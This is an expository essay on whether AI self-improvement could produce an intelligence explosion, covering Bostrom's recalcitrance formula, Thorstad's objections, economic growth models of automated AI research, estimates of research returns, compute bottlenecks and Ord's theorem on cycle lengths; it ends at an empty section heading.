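As in 2008, Yudkowsky then moves from natural selection, a fixed improver, to minds that improve themselves. The step is reasonable, but it assumes that a problem that didn't get much harder for evolution won't get much harder for an engineer. He thinks the difficulty almost certainly follows a different curve for each.

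### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put returns and difficulty into one formula in the book *Superintelligence* (2014):

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is *optimisation power*, the quality-weighted design effort going into improving the system, and $R$ is *recalcitrance*, the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. At first nearly all the effort comes from people. At the *crossover* point, the system begins to supply most of it, and from then on every gain in intelligence also increases the effort. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom thought this increase could produce a fast or medium takeoff even if recalcitrance did not fall.

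The system can increase $O$ by becoming a better designer, but also by running faster or in more copies. The formula therefore covers both fixed and rewritten improvers, and the behaviour of $R$ matters far more to the result. In Bostrom's main example, recalcitrance falls in proportion to $1/I$, and outside effort alone would double intelligence every 18 months. Let both $I$ and the outside effort equal 1 at the crossover, when the system's own effort has just caught up. Then

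$$\frac{dI}{dt} = aI(1 + I), \qquad a = \frac{\ln 2}{18} \text{ per month}$$

The table compares this with two other assumptions about recalcitrance, starting from the same value at the crossover.

| Recalcitrance after the crossover | Time for intelligence to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to $1/I$ | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13.5 years |
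| Rises in proportion to $I$ | 15.4 months | about 2,150 years |

In the first case, intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months. The early stages are similar in all three cases, with first doublings less than eight months apart. A burst of progress just after AI took over most of the work would therefore be weak evidence about whether an explosion was coming.

Bostrom expected low recalcitrance partly because programmers could simplify the first brain emulation, an AI could read a whole library, and developers could buy more hardware. A commenter in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion pointed out that gains from stockpiled hardware and unread text happen only once, so the case for fast growth has to rest on optimisation power. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason why they should continue until AI reaches superintelligence. He notes that humanity already has the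 Library of Congress, which has helped us only to a limited extent. Bostrom also suggested that a single software insight might be enough, or that an AI might pass a threshold in general reasoning and then improve itself. Thorstad thinks these suggestions merely restate the hypothesis.

Bostrom appealed to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to support the claim that recalcitrance falls as $1/I$. If AI systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months with constant effort, each unit of improvement must have been getting easier. Thorstad rejects both the constant effort and the doubling in capacity. The research effort behind each doubling rose 18-fold. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but it is hard to believe that computers became that much more intelligent.

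The rise in effort weakens the argument less than it seems to. Effort rose per doubling, but recalcitrance measures effort per unit, and later doublings add far more transistors than early ones. If effort per doubling rises 18-fold while transistor counts rise 33-million-fold, the effort per extra transistor falls by a factor of nearly two million. Had intelligence kept pace with transistors, it would still go to infinity in Bostrom's model. Yudkowsky similarly notes that the chip maker Intel's spending on research and factories grew exponentially, but more slowly than the power of its chips. The inference fails because of the second half of Thorstad's criticism, that intelligence hasn't kept pace with hardware.

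### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad grants that AI will approach human intelligence, but disputes that growth will then keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Rapid growth often stops early. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and under a well-known 1960 model it would become infinite by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion. Thorstad gives five reasons to expect something similar in AI.

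Thorstad first argues that accelerating growth across several orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence, and showing that it is physically possible isn't enough. How extraordinary the claim is depends on the version. In *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to Thorstad and other critics, Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author who posts as cdkg distinguish a weak hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak one has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk, similarly calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but says it is credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety. Defending the weaker hypothesis is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the whole idea, but it gives up the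 extreme scenarios that Thorstad mainly attacks.

Thorstad next argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from who works on it. Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) adds that even exponentially improving AI could fall behind if the problems became harder at a faster rate.

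Defenders mostly accept that ideas get harder to find, but reply that research effort could grow faster than the difficulty. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites growth models in which automated research produces ideas that support more research, and finds that these models allow explosive growth. Thorstad acknowledges that many such models already include falling research productivity. So his evidence rules out ever-larger gains from constant effort, but leaves open whether difficulty or effort grows faster.

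He also expects bottlenecks. If developers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit, but not the remaining tenth, the whole can become at most ten times faster. But this limit assumes that the algorithm keeps the same steps. A laboratory slowed by long training runs might learn to predict their results from short ones and skip most of the long ones. Bottlenecks are therefore a stronger objection when the improver's methods are fixed than when it can change them.

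Some bottlenecks, such as building factories and power stations, are harder to avoid. Yudkowsky replies that an AI would put its effort where the returns come soonest. A gain of 0.1 per cent an hour, compounded for a year, comes to more than 6,000-fold, compared with 100-fold for an investment that yields its whole return at the end of the year. This comparison assumes that the hourly gains would continue, which Thorstad questions.

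His fourth ground is physical limits. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing in more of them makes chips overheat, and new factories cost billions. The usual reply is that these limits are far above the human level. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the highest possible intelligence, and Yudkowsky calculates that thought could run at least a million times faster than in a brain without breaking any known law of physics. This answers the claim that physics rules out superintelligence, but not the claim that resource shortages will slow progress toward it.

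The last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If this pattern is general, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

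Part of the answer is that programs can improve as well as hardware. Yudkowsky notes that the chess computer Deep Blue had an Elo rating of about 2,700, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. Another part is that whether growth is linear depends on the scale, since linear growth in Elo rating is exponential growth in the odds of beating a given opponent. Chalmers had warned in 2010 that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for another, such as the logarithm of the first. Nobody in this debate has chosen a measure and shown that a higher score on it makes a system a proportionately better designer, and Thorstad can fairly reply that whoever predicts an explosion should do so.

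The argument can also avoid relying on intelligence altogether, since more computing power can run more AI researchers instead of cleverer ones. One commenter on *Rebooting the singularity* observed that doubling a chatbot's thinking time doesn't make its answers twice as good, and that copies of one researcher would share the same blind spots. The co-author answered that copies could work on different problems. A company that hires more engineers also has to settle for weaker ones as it runs out of the best, whereas every copy of an excellent engineer is excellent. The commenter accepted that a few copies would raise output roughly in proportion, but thought a large company made entirely of copies would be "a literal groupthink factory". How far copies can replace better designers is an empirical question on which the proportionality thesis has no bearing.

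### Shared and optional premises

The versions of the argument share fewer premises than the debate suggests. They all assume that returns hold up for long enough, which may mean a handful of cycles or dozens. In the table, "Solomonoff's model" refers to his 1985 model, in which researchers never become more intelligent.

| Premise | Which versions need it |
|---|---|
| AI can do much of the work of improving AI | All |
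| There is room for large improvements | All |
| Gains from one cycle go into the work of the next | All |
| Returns hold up until the predicted result | All |
| Nothing outside the loop stops it, such as a ban or a disaster | All |
| AI reaches general human level first | Chalmers's main argument, though he notes that a less intelligent system could start the loop in principle |
| More intelligent systems are proportionately better designers | Chalmers and Bostrom's example, but not Solomonoff's model |
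| Each further unit of intelligence takes less effort | Bostrom's 18-month example |
| Skill at designing AI brings other abilities with it | Versions that predict superintelligence in general, not just better AI research |
| The lengths of all the cycles have a finite sum | Versions that predict singular growth |
| Each cycle changes the improver's own methods | Yudkowsky's 2008 argument, but not his 2013 one, Chalmers's or Bostrom's |

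## Growth models in which AI labour feeds back into research

Because intelligence has no agreed measure, recent models of an intelligence explosion mostly use the number of researchers instead. In these models, AI systems are extra research workers, and the question is whether they can increase their own number fast enough to keep speeding up. Many of the models use a version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research adds to an economy's technology.

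### Jones's equation for the growth of ideas

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is the number of researchers, and the constant $\delta$ reflects how productive each one is. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work and poor coordination, which economists call "stepping on toes". If $\lambda = 0.5$, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent $\beta$, which is above 0, allows for good ideas getting harder to find, which economists call "fishing out". If $\beta = 0.5$ and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of $A$ cuts its percentage growth rate by about 29 per cent.

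With a constant number of researchers, the growth rate therefore keeps falling. As Ord recounts, Jones argued that economies have kept growing anyway because better technology supported a larger population, which supplied more researchers.

AI could shorten that route. Let $A$ now be software efficiency, meaning the amount of research work that AI systems do per unit of computing power, and let $C$ be the computing power available to them. The total AI labour is then

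$$L = CA$$

A company that halves the computing power each AI researcher needs can run twice as many on the same chips. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Researchers usually assume that $C$ stays fixed, because software can improve much faster than anyone can build chip factories. Solomonoff's 1985 model had a similar loop, but its workforce grew because chips got cheaper.

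### When the equation explodes

Call the combined exponent $p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$, and set both the starting level of $A$ and the constant $\delta C^{\lambda}$ to 1, with time in years. The equation becomes $dA/dt = A^p$, so each small gain $dA$ takes $dA/A^p$ years. Adding up these times all the way to infinity gives the date of the explosion:

$$t^* = \int_1^{\infty} \frac{dA}{A^p} = \frac{1}{p-1} \quad \text{if } p > 1$$

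Efficiency becomes infinite at year 10 if the exponent is 1.1 and at year 2 if it is 1.5. If the exponent is 1 or less, the integral has no finite value and $A$ never becomes infinite.

| Exponent $p$ | $A$ after 1 year | $A$ after 5 years | $A$ after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | infinite at year 10 |
| 1.5 | 4 | infinite at year 2 | – |

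Progress can be fast even below the threshold. An exponent of 0.9 still gives a thousandfold gain in ten years. The threshold determines whether growth speeds up or slows down. At 0.9, the growth rate halves over those ten years, while at 1.1 it doubles within five.

Ord gives an example of growth that accelerates without reaching infinity in finite time. Each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the total number of AI researchers, $A$, perhaps because researchers benefit slightly from each other's work. The equation is then $dA/dt = A \ln A$. Starting from 2, $A$ reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three.

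In the literature, the letter $r$ stands for two quantities. Ord uses it for the exponent $1 + \lambda - \beta$. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use it for the *returns to research*, $\lambda/\beta$, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025). The threshold is 1 for both, and since $\beta$ is positive, both exceed it exactly when $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$.

Away from the threshold, the same ratio can go with different exponents and explosion dates. If $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the ratio is 1.2, the exponent is 1.1, and the explosion comes at year 10. If $\lambda = 0.12$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is still 1.2, but the exponent is 1.02 and the explosion comes at year 50. From here on, $r$ means the ratio. It is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. With $r = 1.2$, doubling the total research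 makes the software about 2.3 times as efficient, which provides more than enough extra workers for the next doubling.

### More workers of the same quality

As in Solomonoff's model, the researchers multiply without becoming more intelligent. Ord therefore says the equation doesn't describe an intelligence explosion, and calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion".

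In every cycle, the researchers must still find a new way to do the same work with less computing power, even though the easier savings are gone. The company must then install the new software and put the extra copies to work on the next improvement. The new software might replace nearly all the code and weights, for example if the researchers train a small network to match a large one. But if the small network proposes and evaluates changes just as the large one did, the improver counts as rewritten only under the wider definition, which includes speed and number of copies.

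In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider AI systems that match human experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems. They estimate that one leading developer's present computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that such companies employ. Even at the current pace of efficiency gains, this AI workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

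Ord regards the efficiency model as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But the model could be too optimistic, since it assumes that enough copies can make up for any lack of ability. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, an early language model, would probably achieve little. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes the same point about people, noting that the standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

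Tadepalli replaces the single quantity of research labour with a range of tasks, some of which only humans can do at first. As software improves, AI becomes more efficient at the tasks it can already do and also becomes able to do new ones. If $A$ rises by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by $\eta$ per cent and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by $\mu$ per cent. An explosion requires both

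$$\lambda\eta > \beta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda\mu > (1-\sigma)\beta$$

The first condition is the earlier threshold with $\eta$ added. In the second, $\sigma$ is the *elasticity of substitution* between tasks, which measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. In this model $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1, so every task remains necessary to some extent.

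Greater efficiency alone isn't enough for a sustained explosion, because the tasks that still need people eventually limit research output. With Tadepalli's central value of $\sigma = 0.61$, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks could raise output to at most about six times what the human staff would produce alone. If AI could do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times, because the staff could concentrate on the remaining tenth. These limits are high, but a sustained explosion needs the limit to keep rising. Teaching AI new tasks isn't enough either, because it spreads the same computing power over more work without adding any workers.

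In Tadepalli's model, more copies of the same worker are not enough until AI can do all the research. Each generation must be able to do something the previous one could not, even if it learned to do so through the same training recipe. Eth and Davidson start their analysis after full automation, when this requirement no longer applies. The two models therefore describe different stages, and Tadepalli says the task model is unsuitable for the later one.

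### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate $r$ without measuring $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately. If research effort and efficiency both grow at constant rates, Jones's equation implies that

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}$$

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises early estimates of $r$ by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. Their best data were for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how much playing strength each update adds, and the researchers converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured research effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. They estimated $r$ at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above or below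 1.

They also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The median estimate of $r$ was above 1 in all four fields, though never by a statistically significant margin. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result because, for each of these four fields, they had only an average rate of progress and a count of authors publishing relevant papers. Bloom and colleagues found an $r$ of about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, so software research seems to have unusually high returns.

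Eth and Davidson compared how quickly efficiency doubled in several areas of software with how quickly research inputs grew, and arrived at a range of 1 to 4. The bottom of that range is exactly at the threshold. Davidson and Thomas Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), used a central value of 1.2, based on computer vision. Tadepalli lists these figures alongside later ones:

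| Source | Field | Central $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

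Chan and colleagues calculate that if $r$ stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance at ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

The data behind these estimates are weak. Ho and Whitfill counted papers on language processing to measure the effort behind language models, but the transformer also relies on residual connections, an idea that came largely from computer vision. Their second method used OpenAI's staff and computing power instead, which left out everything the company had learned from universities. With their growth rates for efficiency, staff and computing power, this method gives an $r$ of about 0.96, lower than the figure from paper counts. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including academic research would raise $r$, because academic resources have probably grown more slowly than those of the companies.

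Tadepalli uses the efficiency of running a model, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run. Most of the other figures for AI measure training efficiency. The best available measure of running efficiency is the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Pooling this with three measures of training efficiency gives growth of 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading laboratories grew at 0.86 on the same scale, so the ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth is 1.07.

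The four measures differ widely and would put $r$ anywhere from about 0.1 to about 1.36. The lowest comes from a study in which researchers retrained old network designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from innovations whose benefits depend on the scale of training, and a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. A company that stopped adding computing power could still use scale-dependent innovations at the scale it had reached, so 0.1 is probably too low. But the study suggests that past software progress depended a lot on growing computing power, and an explosion driven only by software would lack that growth.

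For his second condition, Tadepalli uses the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. His central estimate is 3.45, and anything above 1 meets the condition. When he drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of cases. He does not treat this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 per cent of cases, which is a clearer result. On this evidence, slow progress in making AI workers cheaper is more likely to hold up an explosion than slow progress in teaching them new tasks.

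An $r$ slightly below 1 could still allow a long burst of rapid progress. Suppose that automation increases the research workforce a thousandfold, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.6$, which gives the same $r$ as the chess data. Progress immediately becomes about 32 times as fast. It then slows, but efficiency would have to improve by a factor of about $10^{15}$ before the growth rate fell back to its old level. If $\beta$ were 1, making $r$ equal to 0.5, the growth rate would fall back to that level after a thousandfold improvement.

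These calculations rely heavily on an equation that economists designed for inputs growing by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. Even infinitely many top researchers could not make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

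Experiments also take computing power, and adding researchers doesn't produce more of it. If a laboratory's experiments already use all its chips, a million extra researchers might only make the queue for chips longer. But they might choose better experiments, learn more from each one, or find ways to test ideas on a much smaller scale.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this disagreement as a question about another elasticity of substitution, this time between research computing power $K$ and research labour $L$. They replace $L$ in Jones's equation with a combination of the two:

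$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The weight $\gamma$ reflects the importance of computing power. Labour can largely replace experiments if $\sigma$ is above 1, but both remain essential if it is below 1. When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the formula becomes $F = K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$. The table shows $F$ as labour grows from 1, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and computing power fixed at 1.

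| $\sigma$ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

In the first row, no amount of extra labour can more than double the research effort. An explosion would then be possible only if $\beta$ were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed staff of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any AI. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the original condition $\lambda > \beta$ applies again. At $\sigma = 1$, the condition is $(1-\gamma)\lambda > \beta$, so an explosion is possible but requires higher returns.

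To estimate $\sigma$, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to falling computing prices between 2014 and 2024. If computing power is easy to substitute for labour, a company should buy much more of it per employee as it gets cheaper relative to wages. The companies did so, and the estimate was 2.58, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to computing prices went with a rise of about 2.6 per cent in computing power per employee.

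But the largest models also grew enormously over that period, and results from experiments on small models may not apply to large ones. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of $\sigma$ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, adding researchers does not increase research output unless the number of experiments also increases.

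The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second version, because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance. The second version's estimate therefore depends mostly on changes in staff numbers, so it is weaker evidence for a bottleneck than its fairly small standard error suggests. The first version has better data but leaves out the growing size of the models, which is the main reason to worry about a bottleneck.

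Ho and Whitfill also consider the intermediate case, $\sigma = 1$. They estimate that about two thirds of research spending goes on computing power, which suggests that $\gamma$ is about two thirds. If computing power stays fixed, only a third of the measured return remains, so the central estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and even the top of its range is barely above 1. Tadepalli's 49 per cent does not include this correction, because his model leaves out the computing power used for experiments.

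History gives the objection some support. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, which might be because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas. But companies have had little reason to find out how much progress they could make without more chips, because they have been able to keep buying them. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing what they discover.

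### Changing how researchers experiment

The most direct reply to the compute objection is that researchers could find ways to learn more from each experiment. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted the full-size result, a laboratory could run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. Chan and colleagues note that some predictions from very small tests already work, but that small tests may become less informative as the largest models grow. They regard the evidence as mixed.

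In Whitfill and Wu's model, one such improvement makes research faster but doesn't remove the ceiling. More efficient software doesn't remove it either, because it reduces the compute needed for small experiments and full-size runs in the same proportion. The ceiling would rise indefinitely only if researchers kept finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller tests.

How easily labour can replace experiments affects whether the improver can stay fixed. If the substitution is easy, a growing number of identical researchers may be enough for an explosion. If it isn't, adding identical researchers soon stops helping, and an explosion requires them to keep getting better at designing and interpreting experiments.

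*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) allows for both kinds of feedback by adding up the strength of every route from better algorithms to further improvements. In the direct route, past discoveries make the next one easier or harder. In the route through AI, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems do better research. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms directly speeds up further progress by 0.5 per cent and also raises AI capability by 0.8 per cent, and that each 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up progress by 0.7 per cent. The route through AI then adds $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$, for a total of 1.06. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates even with no growth in staff or computing power.

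Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with current systems using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if a one-point rise on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent, based on how much engineers say AI helps them. The loop therefore seems too weak to sustain acceleration at present, though they think it has been getting stronger.

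Passing 15 per cent would not guarantee a lasting explosion, because the strength of each route can change. A shortage of good data, or of computing power for experiments or for running AI researchers, could weaken the loop again. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other valuable work. Chan and colleagues expect data to be less of a problem for AI research than for fields such as biology, because AI agents can often test a change to a program quickly.

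Another reply to the compute objection is to drop the assumption that computing power stays fixed. AI could also help design and manufacture chips, and the money it earned could pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that help each other in this way. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to singular growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

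Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration alone at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. The loops that seem most likely to overcome diminishing returns are also the slowest, because better chips need new manufacturing processes and more chips need new factories.

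## Why the length of each cycle limits how fast growth can become

Most growth models leave out this slowness and treat an improvement as useful the moment researchers find it, with no training run, test or factory in between. But in August 2026, Ord showed that if every cycle takes at least some minimum time, growth can't be singular, however large the gains are.

### Growth between exponential and singular

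In the equation $dA/dt = A^p$, growth that is faster than exponential is always singular, because any exponent above 1 makes $A$ infinite at some date. Ord points out that this is a result of using a power of $A$. Under a general rule $dA/dt = f(A)$, growth is faster than exponential if the growth rate, $f(A)/A$, rises without limit as $A$ grows. Whether it is also singular depends on how long $A$ takes to climb from its starting level $A_0$ to infinity. If $f(A)$ is always positive, that time is

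$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

Growth is singular if this integral is finite. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) applies a similar test to self-improving AI, also in continuous time.

The rule $dA/dt = A \ln A$ from the previous section fails the test. Its growth rate, $\ln A$, rises without limit, but the time needed to reach a level $A$ is $\ln\ln A - \ln\ln A_0$, which has no upper limit either. The solution is a double exponential:

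$$A(t) = A_0^{\,e^t}$$

If $A$ starts at 2 and time is measured in years, $A$ passes $10^{80}$, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, after about 5.6 years, but it remains finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, $A$ becomes infinite after about 1.4 years.

Ord later found that Kurzweil had preferred the $A \ln A$ form in a 2003 exchange with Moravec and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity. Kurzweil did not see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world", and thought double-exponential growth was already visible in long-run data. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) found the same boundary with slightly different formulas. He also found that multiplying by the logarithm of the logarithm as well gives a triple exponential,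 and that each further layer adds another exponential, but none of these produces a singularity.

In continuous models, few rules produce this intermediate kind of growth. Ord thinks that even a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find could push growth out of this range. When improvement comes in steps, however, intermediate growth is the normal case.

### Cycles as separate steps

When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the volume rises in steps so short that a continuous equation describes them well, but an AI company's cycle may last months. Ord calls the time a cycle takes its *generation time*, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

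Suppose a company completes a cycle every three months and each cycle adds $A^2$ to $A$. Starting from 2, $A$ reaches 6, then 42, then 1,806 after nine months, and about 3.3 million after a year. After two years it has 105 digits but is still finite, because only eight cycles have finished and each added a finite amount. It will be finite on every later date for the same reason. Under the corresponding continuous equation, $A$ becomes infinite after six and a half weeks, halfway through the first cycle.

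Now suppose that each cycle adds only 1 but takes half as long as the one before. The first takes six months, the second three months, the third six weeks. Infinitely many cycles fit into one year, so $A$ passes every finite number before the year ends. This growth is singular, although $A$ stays small for almost the whole year. About eight and a half hours remain when $A$ reaches 12, and less time than light takes to cross an atom remains when it reaches 100.

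Ord's theorem covers both examples. Let $T_n$ be the generation time of the $n$th cycle and $\Delta A_n$ the amount that cycle adds. Growth is singular exactly when

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \text{ is finite} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so $A$ is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, $A$ can't pass every finite level. So $A$ can pass every finite level by some date only if the generation times have a finite total and the gains don't. These two conditions are also sufficient, because infinitely many cycles then finish before the total of the generation times has elapsed, and their gains take $A$ past every finite level by then.

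Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the $n$th cycle takes $1/n$ years and multiplies $A$ by $2^A$. Starting from 1, $A$ has 620 digits after 25 months, but it never becomes infinite because the cycle lengths have no finite sum. In another, the $n$th cycle takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years and adds only $1/n$. This growth is singular, but $A$ takes about a century to become infinite and has gained only about 69 after fifty years. Singular growth can therefore be far slower than non-singular growth for decades.

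Generation time is also easy to confuse with doubling time, which depends on the size of the gains as well as the length of the cycle. The company's cycles all last three months, but its doubling time falls from almost two months in the first cycle to about eight days in the fourth. If the doubling time shrinks towards zero, growth is faster than exponential, but we need the generation time to tell whether it is singular.

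Real laboratories may not improve in separate steps, since they continue their research while a model trains. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which research is continuous but new software takes a fixed time to deploy, so the AI workforce always runs on older software. Growth is still never singular in this model, whatever the returns to research. If the delay is three months, software that already exists determines the size of the workforce for the first three months, so $A$ can grow by only a finite amount in that time. The same is true of every three months that follow.

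In one example, the returns to research are about 1.39 and software efficiency at first doubles roughly every four and a half months. Without a delay, efficiency becomes infinite after about 17 months. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of efficiency eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a thousandfold gain would become a millionfold gain 6.4 months later. The result assumes that all AI labour is subject to the delay, so it doesn't cover systems in which some improvements take effect instantly.

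### How quickly the cycles must shorten

If a cycle's length depends only on how fast the machines run, the theorem gives how quickly they must speed up for the total time to be finite. Suppose the $n$th generation is $n$ times as fast as the first. The second cycle then takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long, and so on, and the total time is infinite. If the $n$th generation is $n^2$ times as fast, the total is about 1.64 times the first cycle. With a first cycle of two years, growth becomes infinite after 3.3 years, sooner than the four years in Solomonoff's example of repeated halving, because the early cycles shorten faster.

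Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had already found a similar divide in a continuous model. If the world's computing power grew in proportion to its knowledge, knowledge grew only exponentially, but if computing power grew as the square of knowledge, knowledge reached infinity in a finite time. Moravec's 2003 formulas narrowed the gap between the two cases, and Ord restates the threshold in terms of machine generations. Speed-ups of $n \ln n$ or $n \ln n \ln\ln n$ are still slightly too slow to produce a singularity, as are longer products of the same kind, but raising the last factor of any of them to a power above 1 is enough.

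Singular growth therefore requires cycles to get shorter. The example of repeated halving showed that researchers can produce singular growth by getting faster, without changing their methods. Ord's theorem shows that an improver could redesign all its methods every three months, make a larger gain each time, and still never produce singular growth. So if changes of speed don't count as rewriting, rewriting the improver is neither necessary nor sufficient. But a real cycle includes steps that don't get shorter just because the researchers think faster.

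### What sets a minimum

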